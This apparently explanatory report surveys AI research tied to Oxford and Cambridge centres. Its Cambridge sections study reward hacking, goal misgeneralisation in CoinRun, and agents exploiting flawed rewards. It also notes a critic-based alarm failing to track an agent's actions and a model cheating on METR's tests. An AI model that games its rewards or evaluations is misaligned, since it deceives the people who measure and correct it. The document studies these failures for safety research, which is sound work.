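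Rising employment does not refute a claim about what machines could do, and it is very hard for any employment figures to refute such a claim when it has no firm date and makes no prediction about actual jobs. Coelli and Borland tested whether the probabilities added anything to what economists already knew, which is a fairer test than the think tank's headline. The probabilities added little over those five years.

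In 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT, Frey and Osborne revisited their 2013 estimate in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They had originally put journalists, scientists and software engineers at low risk because those jobs required creativity, and they now asked whether they had underestimated what machines would soon do. They accepted that language models could handle some creative and social tasks, and expected the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear. They still thought that face-to-face relationships and radically new ideas would remain largely human. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* reports that they also expected creative professionals to face more competition and lower pay as content became easier to produce.

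They also suggested that language models might not become much more capable, because training data was running short and computing was expensive, but models have since advanced far beyond GPT-4, the leading model they discussed. The dispute about tasks and occupations remains relevant. In November 2026, the Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* described AI as ready to take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

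Criticism of Frey and Osborne's method has continued. *Methodological implications of using machine learning to estimate* (2025), published in the same journal as the original study, concludes that the method was not robust enough to give reliable results. It finds similar problems in recent studies of generative AI and work.

### Estimating what slowed COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, FHI researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project. Sandberg reports that it provided analysis for officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. The work led to *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, which came out in *Science* in December 2020.

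OATML credits the paper to researchers from nine universities, led by two of its doctoral students, Sören Mindermann and Jan Brauner, with Mrinank Sharma of Oxford's statistics department. Brauner later worked on the lie detector. OATML does not mention FHI in its announcement, so it is hard to tell how much the institute contributed beyond starting the project.

The researchers wanted to estimate how much each government measure reduced the spread of the virus. Their model concerns the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. The epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Each measure cuts R by a percentage. With two measures that cut it by fractions a and b,

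R = R₀ × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where R₀ is the value without either measure.

In an invented example, R₀ is 3, closing schools cuts R by 40% and banning large gatherings cuts it by 50%. Closing schools alone brings R down to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the epidemic still grows. Adding the ban brings it down to 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the epidemic shrinks. The combined reduction is 70%, not 90%, because the second measure reduces the R that remains after the first.

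Small errors can change the conclusion. If the ban really cuts R by only 40%, R falls to 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, and cases keep rising. A government therefore needs to know the range of plausible effects as well as the best estimate.

The effects of measures that start together are also difficult to separate. If every country closed schools and banned gatherings on the same day, and R fell from 3 to 0.9, the data would fit equally well whether one measure had cut R by 40% and the other by 50%, or one had cut it by 70% and the other had done nothing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need data from places that introduced the measures at different times or used only one of them.

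The multiplication also assumes that a measure has the same percentage effect whatever other measures are in force, which may not be true. Closing restaurants, for example, will probably achieve less if people have already been ordered to stay at home.

Such modelling choices can affect the estimates, so researchers need to check whether the estimates hold when the model is changed in reasonable ways. OATML members also contributed to a paper on the robustness of these estimates, accepted in September 2020 by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2021 Brauner and Mindermann presented related work on mask-wearing to the UK Cabinet Office and advised it on mask policy. In 2022 they, Sharma and Yarin Gal won an Oxford award for social impact.

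### Why these projects were easy to share

Both projects started with a question that people outside machine learning already wanted answered, and the researchers could use methods they already knew. Osborne brought experience with probabilistic models to an economic question that Frey understood better. They took their classifier from a standard software toolbox, and O\*NET and the official employment figures were public. The COVID-19 researchers could also use governments' published figures for cases and deaths. Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, had to produce their own data by overseeing agents for hours.

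The researchers could also publish in established venues. *The future of employment* appeared online in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* a year after the journal received it in September 2015, with only minor changes from the working paper. The epidemic work suited both a general science journal and a machine learning conference, so the doctoral students could take part without giving up publications in their own field.

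This convenience came partly from needing little new machine learning. Frey and Osborne applied an existing algorithm to jobs, so their paper is a weak example of technical output as defined earlier. The NeurIPS paper is probably a better example because it examined how far the estimation methods could be trusted.

The jobs study was also unusually easy to reuse. Anyone with employment figures for another country could combine them with the 702 probabilities to get a national estimate. The University of Oxford reports that the Bank of England did a similar exercise and estimated that up to 15 million British jobs were at risk. It also reports that a BBC web page where people could look up their own job had 1.3 million views on its first day. Coelli and Borland found more than 4,100 citations of the study on Google Scholar on 29 August 2019. The University of Oxford reported 7,625 citations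 on 22 August 2020, though some of these came from researchers who thought the estimate was wrong.

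## Trustworthy machine learning in Cambridge Engineering

Adrian Weller and David Krueger linked Cambridge's engineering department to the centres. Weller held posts in the department and at CFI, and he advised CSER. Krueger, also a member of the department, was affiliated with CSER. Both studied when people can rely on machine learning, but for different reasons. In the Future of Life Institute's *Adrian Weller*, Weller said he was interested in existential safety because he wanted AI to be developed and used safely and ethically. Krueger wrote on an AI safety forum that he was interested in any work, inside or outside machine learning, that could reduce the risk of out-of-control AI systems causing human extinction.

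### Weller's two posts

Weller earned a doctorate in computer science at Columbia University and held senior jobs in finance. By October 2018 he was a senior research fellow in machine learning at Cambridge and also at CFI, where he led a project on trust and transparency, according to the host's introduction to his lecture *Trust Transparency and AI* (Weller, 2018). He later became CFI's programme director for Trust and Society. The University of Cambridge's *Adrian Weller* also lists him as an adviser to CSER and as head of safe and ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, so he divided his time between the centres and at least two other employers.

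The University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency* divides the CFI project into three strands. The transparency strand would make the reasons for an AI system's decisions understandable to people. The reliability strand would help systems perform well in settings unlike those they were trained in, for instance by switching to a fallback when they detect that their surroundings have changed too much. The trustworthiness strand would examine whether machines should infer what people believe and want, which could help machines cooperate with people but also deceive them.

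As with Ghahramani, not everything Weller published under his dual appointment was the work of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The centre's page *Adrian Weller* lists a report on computing power and AI governance, which he wrote with Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin of CSER, among others. It also lists a paper on faster optimisation with orthogonal matrices, a topic in ordinary machine learning. The paper is technical, but it is hard to see what CFI contributed to it beyond part of Weller's time.

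### Who uses explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, an interview study by Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), is a better example of what CFI's project did. Umang Bhatt and Weller both listed CFI as an affiliation alongside the University of Cambridge. The study examined how organisations used "local" explanations, which explain a single decision, such as a model's rejection of one person's loan application.

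The researchers drew on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Roughly 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They mostly wanted help finding out why a model performed badly. Interviews with the other 30 or so, from about 20 organisations, covered what the organisations had tried, who saw the explanations and how well they worked.

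The most common technique was to score how much each input, or feature, contributed to a decision, usually with Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For example, a lender's model might raise an applicant's score by 20 points given only her income, by 10 given only her age, and by 50 given both. Income adds 20 points if it is included first and 50 − 10 = 40 if it is included after age, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. Age adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The lender could then attribute 60% of the increase to income and 40% to age.

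With two features there are only four combinations to consider. One data scientist in the study had a model with 60 features, or about a billion billion combinations, so in practice software estimates the values.

Another technique is the counterfactual explanation, which looks for the smallest change that would have altered the decision. If x is the applicant's data and f is the model, it finds the c that minimises

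d(x, c), subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

where d measures the distance between the real applicant and the hypothetical one. The answer might be that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. This is easy to understand, but the nearest hypothetical applicant may be impossible, such as one who is ten years younger.

Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations mostly went to the engineers who had built the models. Of the eight uses they tabulated, five were for engineers, three were for loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators, and none was for the people affected by the decisions.

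Two of the cases help to explain why. One company had trained a model to detect drivers raising their cheeks. Its explanations showed that the model relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer can use that to correct the model, but it would only puzzle a driver. An insurer wanted to tell customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept choosing extremely unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premiums.

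Organisations also worried that explanations would disagree with experts' judgement or reveal private data. Bhatt and colleagues recommended that organisations first decide who an explanation is for, ask those people what they need, and establish how they will use it.

The sample may have inflated the engineers' share. About half of the second group were research scientists or engineers and the rest were executives and professors, so nobody spoke as a loan applicant or an insured driver. Most of the organisations also belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. Still, a company that explained its decisions to customers would have had good reason to mention it, so the main finding is probably right for these organisations at that time.

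DeepMind supported Bhatt and the Leverhulme Trust supported Weller, both through CFI. The paper is therefore joint work between CFI and the Engineering department, though Weller and Bhatt each belonged to both. It reports what people said about existing methods and doesn't test a model or propose an algorithm, so it isn't technical output as defined earlier.

### Krueger's group

Krueger came to Cambridge in 2021 as an assistant professor, after training in deep learning at the University of Montreal. His group, part of the engineering department's Computational and Biological Learning Lab, worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend.

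Donors interested in existential risk paid for some of this work directly, so an engineering professor could evidently raise money for safety research without going through a centre. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 over four years for Krueger's research, in a grant investigated by Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's first technical researchers. Another funder awarded $200,000 for computing in February 2021, according to the grant page *David Krueger*, partly because the group had fewer than two graphics processors per member and none of the most advanced kind. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* also lists Krueger under truthful and honest AI.

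Krueger's tie to CSER is less clear. Mila, the Montreal AI institute where he now works, lists him as affiliated with CSER in its profile *David Scott Krueger*, but an affiliation need not involve a salary or a grant.

### The moved coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the group's best-known paper on alignment, began outside Cambridge. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and their co-authors met through the AI Safety Camp, which brings people together to work on safety projects. Langosco was later Krueger's doctoral student, according to Open Philanthropy. The paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2022.

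"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun, the game in which OATML's agents had fallen into lava on new levels. Those agents had failed through lack of competence, whereas Langosco and colleagues were interested in agents that remain competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal.

They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. The layouts, enemies and obstacles varied, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. It learned to reach the coin reliably.

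The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach, and tested the agent without further training. It still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the second was apparently easier to learn.

The reward was correct because the agent received it only for collecting the coin. A designer who checked the reward would have found no mistake, and one who watched the training would have seen the agent collect coin after coin.

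An obvious objection is that the agent's training didn't establish which goal its designers meant. Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. If training is equally consistent with two goals, the outcome depends on which one the learning method favours. The same ambiguity arose in another of their experiments, in which they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, and it's not obvious that this was wrong.

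More varied training can remove the ambiguity. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. This is encouraging for designers who know what to vary, but CoinRun's levels already varied in many other ways, which did not help because the coin's position stayed the same.

Other experiments show that an agent may prefer the wrong goal even when training gives it some evidence against that goal. In one maze, a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers instead trained mice with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner, the mice still relied on location until that region was quite large.

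In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it had.

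### What had the agent learned?

Langosco and colleagues looked more closely at the CoinRun agent, which had an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave much higher estimates near the end of a level, but across 950 images its estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible.

The researchers next made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, so an agent guided by that estimate should have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. This is a problem for alarms that rely on a critic's estimates, like the one in Oxford's CoinRun study, because the estimates may not reflect what the agent is about to do.

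To define goal misgeneralisation formally, the paper compares two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule with no goal in view. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

where p_agt is the probability of the path under the first explanation and p_dev is its probability under the second.

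Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, who had worked on safe interruption with FHI, tested the definition in a small grid. One policy went to where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 7% for another policy, which had memorised a route and moved randomly when it started somewhere else. The definition therefore distinguished pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence, but the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

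Krueger joined the project after the first preprint. He proposed this definition and the experiment with the region of cheese, and did much of the writing. The paper lists the AI Safety Camp and Open Philanthropy as funders and mentions none of the three centres, even though CFI's reliability strand was meant to study the same subject, systems that go wrong in settings unlike their training.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which Krueger co-wrote, proposes a training method that makes this failure less likely. Regret is the difference between the best reward possible on a level and the reward the agent gets. Suppose, for illustration, that one training level in 1,000 has the coin in an unusual place. An agent that always runs right loses 10 points on that level, which lowers its average by only 0.01, so ordinary training creates little pressure to correct it.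 But its worst regret is the full 10 points, so a method that minimises the worst regret has to improve the agent's performance on that level.

The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In its grid experiments, existing regret-based methods were less prone to the problem than ordinary randomised training, though they did not always find the policy required by the theory. These methods still need training levels where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour.

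### When the reward is wrong

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Krueger's group also studied reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flawed reward. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they described as the first formal definition. They compared the true reward, which captures what people want, with a proxy, which is what the agent receives. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

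J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The two rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders. If no two policies are ranked this way, the pair of rewards is unhackable, and improving the agent's score on the proxy can never make the true result worse.

Their example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. These two policies make the pair hackable:

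| What the robot cleans | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The problem disappears if the owner rewards the robot for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. The kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms, so its value can't outweigh a difference in the proxy.

But this holds only while the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also act at random. One policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, for an expected reward of 0.5 on both measures. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. It earns only 0.4 from the proxy but is really worth 1.4. The proxy now prefers the worse policy. (These two policies are invented, but the principle is the paper's.)

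Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This holds in every environment their theory covers, because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing. Small changes in those frequencies can therefore raise the proxy reward at the expense of something it leaves out. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only those nearly free of randomness, does not remove the problem.

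Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, so an owner could in principle let the robot choose from a fixed list. The researchers concluded that preventing reward hacking in practice means restricting the agent's policies, limiting how hard it optimises, or not relying on reward maximisation.

The definition is very strict, as they acknowledged, because a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find them. Their example was a dishwashing agent that solves climate change. That would score badly as dishwashing and very well by human values, so it technically makes the dishwashing reward hackable, but nobody need worry that the agent will learn to do this. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee that an agent trained on an imperfect reward will do no harm, but it does not show that such an agent will do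 harm.

Researchers still use the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical, but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward. This restriction makes a guarantee possible again, but the guarantee doesn't cover other policies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey of the subject, distinguishes flawed rewards from loopholes in the training environment, but notes that they overlap.

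In 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. This now looks too optimistic, given that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests.

Joar Skalse was at Oxford, Nikolaus Howe at Mila, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Krueger at Cambridge. None of them listed an existential-risk centre as an affiliation. The paper is clearly technical, but it is joint work only if Krueger's affiliation with CSER counts as employment or funding, which seems doubtful.

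### A paper with 22 authors

Weller, Krueger and CSER's John Burden co-wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), a paper about the risks of giving AI systems more independence. Its 22 authors, 14 of them in Cambridge, also included Bhatt, Langosco and Krasheninnikov. Burden was the only one to give a centre as his affiliation. Weller acknowledged Leverhulme funding through CFI, and the authors thanked Avin for comments.

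The paper treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more it has these characteristics, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: people give it a goal without saying how to achieve it.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if it were designed to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predicts far ahead.

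For example, a person using a search engine to write a literature review chooses the queries, reads the papers and takes the notes. A more agentic system would need only the topic. Chan and colleagues do not count a factory robot as agentic, even though it may work for a long time without an operator, because its actions affect only the product it is making.

They expected such systems to cause harm that builds up slowly from many small decisions, and cited evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also feared that people would hand over important decisions in steps too small to cause alarm, or that the companies that own the systems would gain even more power. Part of their argument came from the two earlier Cambridge papers. Skalse and colleagues had found that it is difficult to specify the right objective,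 and Langosco and colleagues had found that a system trained on the right one may still behave differently in other settings.

Some critics think that calling software an agent lets its makers escape blame. Chan and colleagues replied that people can be responsible for what their agents do, just as the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring. They also argued that denying machines any agency would make it harder to notice when people are giving up their own. Their answer is reasonable in principle, but a company facing a lawsuit may well still call its software an agent to avoid blame.

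The paper is joint work, since Burden worked at CSER and Krueger led a machine learning group. But it is not technical output, because it contains no proof, algorithm or experiment. Its most technical suggestion is to measure how agentic a system is and set a threshold above which developers could not use it in sensitive areas such as health care. Taking that measurement would have been technical, but the authors left it to future work. Their decision to look ahead has proved sound. Many programmers now delegate work to software agents, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how developers supervise them, cites the paper.

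| Paper | Centre named | Joint work | Technical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | CFI, as affiliation and source of funds | Yes | No |
| Langosco and colleagues | None | Doubtful | Yes |
| Skalse and colleagues | None | Doubtful | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | CSER as affiliation, CFI as source of funds | Yes | No |

None of the four papers is both joint and technical. The joint papers, written by people from a centre and the department, are about how organisations use AI or how it might affect society. The department's technical work on alignment does not name a centre. Four papers are too few to establish a rule, and Weller's technical publications would complicate one.

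### Montreal and after

The University of Cambridge still lists Weller as both a director of research in machine learning and CFI's programme director for Trust and Society. He therefore still connects the department and CFI, although Ghahramani is no longer deputy director.

Krueger spent part of 2023 as a research director at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. He left Cambridge in 2024. According to CIFAR's *David Krueger*, he became an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and, in 2025, received a research chair from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair* describes much the same research interests he had in Cambridge, including alignment failures and how AI systems learn and generalise.

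Krueger has since moved towards campaigning. In *AI is not inevitable*, he announced a non-profit called Evitable, which aims to inform and organise the public and end the race to develop superintelligence. He argued that the obstacles to ending the race were political, not technical. By January 2026 he was Evitable's chief executive, according to *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026). He is on leave from his Montreal post for the year and is not taking new students.

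## Testing AI with methods from animal psychology in Cambridge

CFI also has a longer technical programme, with little involvement from the engineering department. Since 2019, researchers in its Kinds of Intelligence project have been measuring what AI systems can do, at first with tests psychologists designed for animals and more recently with scales for language models.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

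Developers in the 2010s usually tested a reinforcement learning agent on the game it had trained on, or on new levels of the same game. A high score could mean that the agent had merely learned a routine. Animal psychologists have a similar problem, because a crow that gets food out of a box may have worked out how the box operates or may be repeating movements that succeeded before. The psychologists therefore vary the task, and often count only an animal's first attempt at it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Animal AI Olympics Tests AI on Intelligence Tasks for Crows and Chimps*, Matthew Crosby, one of the competition's organisers, gave this as the reason for borrowing their tests.

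The tests take place in a simulated arena, which Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, designed to resemble an animal laboratory. The agent is a ball that can move forwards or backwards and turn. It sees the arena through a camera and senses its own speed. Touching a green sphere earns a reward and ends the test, a yellow one adds reward without ending it, and a red one costs reward and ends it. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, transparent tubes and boxes that the agent can push, or turn off the lights. These are some of the tests they built:

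- Detours: food lies behind a barrier, or inside a transparent tube that opens at the sides, so the agent has to move away from the food to reach it.
- Spatial elimination: the food is out of sight, and only one wall is in a position to hide it.
- Object permanence: food rolls out of sight, and the agent has to go and look for it. Chicks a few days old understand that a hidden object still exists.
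- Tool use: the agent has to push a block or box to get at food that it cannot otherwise reach.

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the 2019 competition. Sixty teams had four months to train an agent. They could build any practice arena from the same objects as the tests, but the organisers kept the 900 tests (300 tasks in three versions each) secret and gave teams only their scores. GoodAI, one of the sponsors, lists three overall places and separate prizes for each category in *Animal olympics results*. An agent called Trrrrr, by Denys Makoviichuk, came first, ahead of ironbar and Sirius.

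The table shows the share of tests passed in eight of the twelve categories. The organisers wrote the hand-coded agent, which simply moved towards the colours of food and away from the colours of danger. The average covers only entries that beat this agent overall.

| Category | Hand-coded agent | Average entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory tasks | 56.7% | 61.0% | 75.6% |
| Choice between two visible options | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
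| Counting | 41.1% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Support and gravity | 40.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Detours | 0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Spatial elimination | 0% | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Object permanence | 0% | 8.0% | 25.6% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |

The entries did fairly well when the food was in plain view and badly when they had to infer where it was or move something to get it.

### Children in the same arena

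The organisers chose tasks that at least some animals can do in real laboratories, but no animals took the simulated versions. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks into an online game and compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's agents. They had excluded any child or agent that failed at least half of the easiest tasks, which removed many of the weaker agents.

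On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well at collecting visible food and choosing between visible rewards, but the children did significantly better at everything else. Trrrrr and ironbar each earned about 49%, which put them at the 22nd percentile of the children. When food lay behind a transparent barrier, both agents drove into the barrier and kept pushing.

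The conditions were not quite equal. The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions, and could learn from one task to the next. They also played at home, where a parent might have helped. But they had to learn the controls in a few practice rounds, and those used to video games with a joystick tended to do better. Age made no clear difference. The gap on the harder tasks is probably too large to be explained by these differences in conditions.

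### What a passed test measures

The main objection to this approach is that a test made for an animal may not measure the same ability in a machine. A psychologist can assume that a rat wants food, can recognise it and knows how to push things. An agent has to learn all of this, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. In the tests of support and gravity, for example, the average entry did worse than the hand-coded agent. Crosby and colleagues found that many agents did not recognise food in the top half of their view, presumably because they had trained mainly with food on the floor.

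The simulation can also change what people need to do to pass a test. Infants under one can pull a string to bring an object closer, yet children aged 6 to 10 did poorly on the arena's version. Voudouris and colleagues suggested this was because the agent can't pull, and the hook is so large that a player can't see the whole scene at once.

Agents can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. The hand-coded agent passed 41% of the counting tests by comparing the colours on the two sides of its view. In two tests of waiting for a better reward, ironbar passed only the first and Trrrrr only the second. Voudouris and colleagues took this as a sign that neither agent had a general ability to wait, and that each had passed because of some detail of the layout.

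Beyret and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They therefore gave each agent many different tests of the same skill, since a shortcut that works in one arrangement will usually fail in another. Later results support this approach. Trrrrr did well when food was inside a Y-shaped fence, but very badly when the agent started inside the fence. Varying the tests is a good way to expose shortcuts, but it cannot show that a machine that passes every version tracks a hidden object in the same way as a chick, although someone deciding whether to rely on the machine mostly needs to know whether it will keep passing.

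Another difficulty is that a score depends on the agent's training as well as its learning method. Beyret and colleagues trained two agents with the same method, proximal policy optimisation, but one practised on simple mazes on a two-by-two grid and the other on arenas with randomly placed walls.

| Test | Trained on two-by-two mazes | Trained on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two maze | 99% | 64% |
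| Three-by-three maze | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled maze | 55% | 53% |
| Circular maze | 41% | 39% |

The first agent was far better at the mazes it knew, but the advantage had almost gone by the time the mazes looked unfamiliar.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025), an update of the 2019 paper, found an even larger effect of this sort. Trrrrr and ironbar had both used customised versions of proximal policy optimisation with practice arenas that their makers designed. An agent trained with a standard version would have come 61st out of 64, one place below an agent that moved at random. Dreamer-v3, a newer method that had done very well in the game Minecraft, would have come 25th. Both new agents had practised on one version of every task in the test, while the competitors never saw the test.

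The arena is still in use. *Articulated Animal AI*, a 2024 extension, gives the agent limbs, and other researchers have used the original to test language models that can process images.

### Capability, generality and control

An average score also hides which tasks an agent fails. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) proposed replacing it with three quantities, because they thought people confused the three when discussing "superintelligence". They started from the agent characteristic curve, which plots an agent's chance of success against the difficulty of the task.

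- Capability is the area under the curve.
- Generality is how steeply the curve falls.
- Control is how deliberate and predictable the agent's behaviour is when it succeeds.

To draw the curve, they needed a measure of difficulty that did not depend on the agent. Their example was a grid in which an agent has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal. They defined the difficulty of a grid as

h = 1 − P(an agent moving at random reaches the goal)

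so a grid that a random agent solves 90% of the time has a difficulty of 0.1.

The following example uses invented numbers and five equally common levels of difficulty. Agent A reaches only nearby goals. Agent B trained with the goal always in the upper half of the grid and reaches only goals there.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
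| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If each level is one unit wide, the area under both curves is 2.5, so the agents are equally capable. But A is more general in this sense because its curve falls steeply. It has no gaps among the easy tasks, so its owner can safely give it anything at levels 1 and 2. B can solve some tasks at every level, which A cannot, but it may fail at the simplest task.

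Capability also has the advantage that, unlike the average, it doesn't fall when the examiner adds levels that are too hard for A. Five more such levels would lower A's average to 25% but leave its capability at 2.5.

For control, Burden and Hernández-Orallo used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. An agent's control in a grid is

c = H_max − H

where H is the entropy of the squares the agent is likely to visit and H_max is the highest possible value. They average this over the grids where the agent usually succeeds. If some squares are pits that the agent can't climb out of, they argued, an agent with more control will fall into them less often, because it strays less from a successful path.

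This argument has a gap, because control covers only grids where the agent usually succeeds, while the risk of falling covers all of them. An agent that always heads straight for the goal has high control but falls into every pit in its path. Burden and Hernández-Orallo did accept that a capable and general agent may still be risky, and that predictable behaviour helps only if the system's aims are compatible with safety. They called for experiments but reported none of their own.

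### Language models that rarely decline to answer

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared several families of language models in three respects: whether a model's errors matched the difficulty that people perceived, whether it avoided questions it could not answer, and whether it was sensitive to the wording of a question. The paper relied on perceived difficulty because the difficulty of a question to a chatbot cannot be defined by how often a random walk answers it.

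The models generally did better on questions that people found easy. But making models larger and training them to follow instructions did not create a range of easy questions where they made no mistakes, or where people could at least catch the mistakes. In Burden and Hernández-Orallo's terms, the curves started to fall too early.

A more worrying change was that early models often avoided a question, while later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, an older model answers 40 correctly and 10 wrongly and avoids 50, while a newer one answers 70 correctly and 28 wrongly and avoids 2. The newer model gets more right, but 29% of its answers are wrong, compared with 20% of the older model's. Its users therefore have to check more carefully, and the study found that people often overlooked errors. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language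 models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert concluded that supervision by users was not the solution.

It is debatable whether a model that gets more questions right should be called "less reliable". The description is fair for someone who needs to know which answers to trust, but less so for someone who can easily check every answer, for example by running a program. The study also predates the reasoning models that now dominate. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples, which they described as anecdotal, show that the failures still occurred in 2024 but not how often.

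### A common scale for questions and models

Hernández-Orallo next worked with Zhou on a way to predict which questions a model will get wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics, each of which scores a question from 0 to 5 or more on one kind of demand. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern areas of knowledge, and two concern other sources of difficulty. A question about a child who looks for a marble where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it, may score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

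OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which made 289,944 scores. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success against each demand. The curve has roughly the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

where d is the demand of the question, a is the model's ability and k is how sharply success falls, which the 2020 paper had called generality. When d equals a, the model has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. To stop other demands from distorting that figure, the researchers used only questions on which no other demand was higher, which left about 3,800.

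A model's ability, unlike its average score, does not depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the 3,800 questions correctly. If an examiner repeated the hardest ones 500 times, Llama's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

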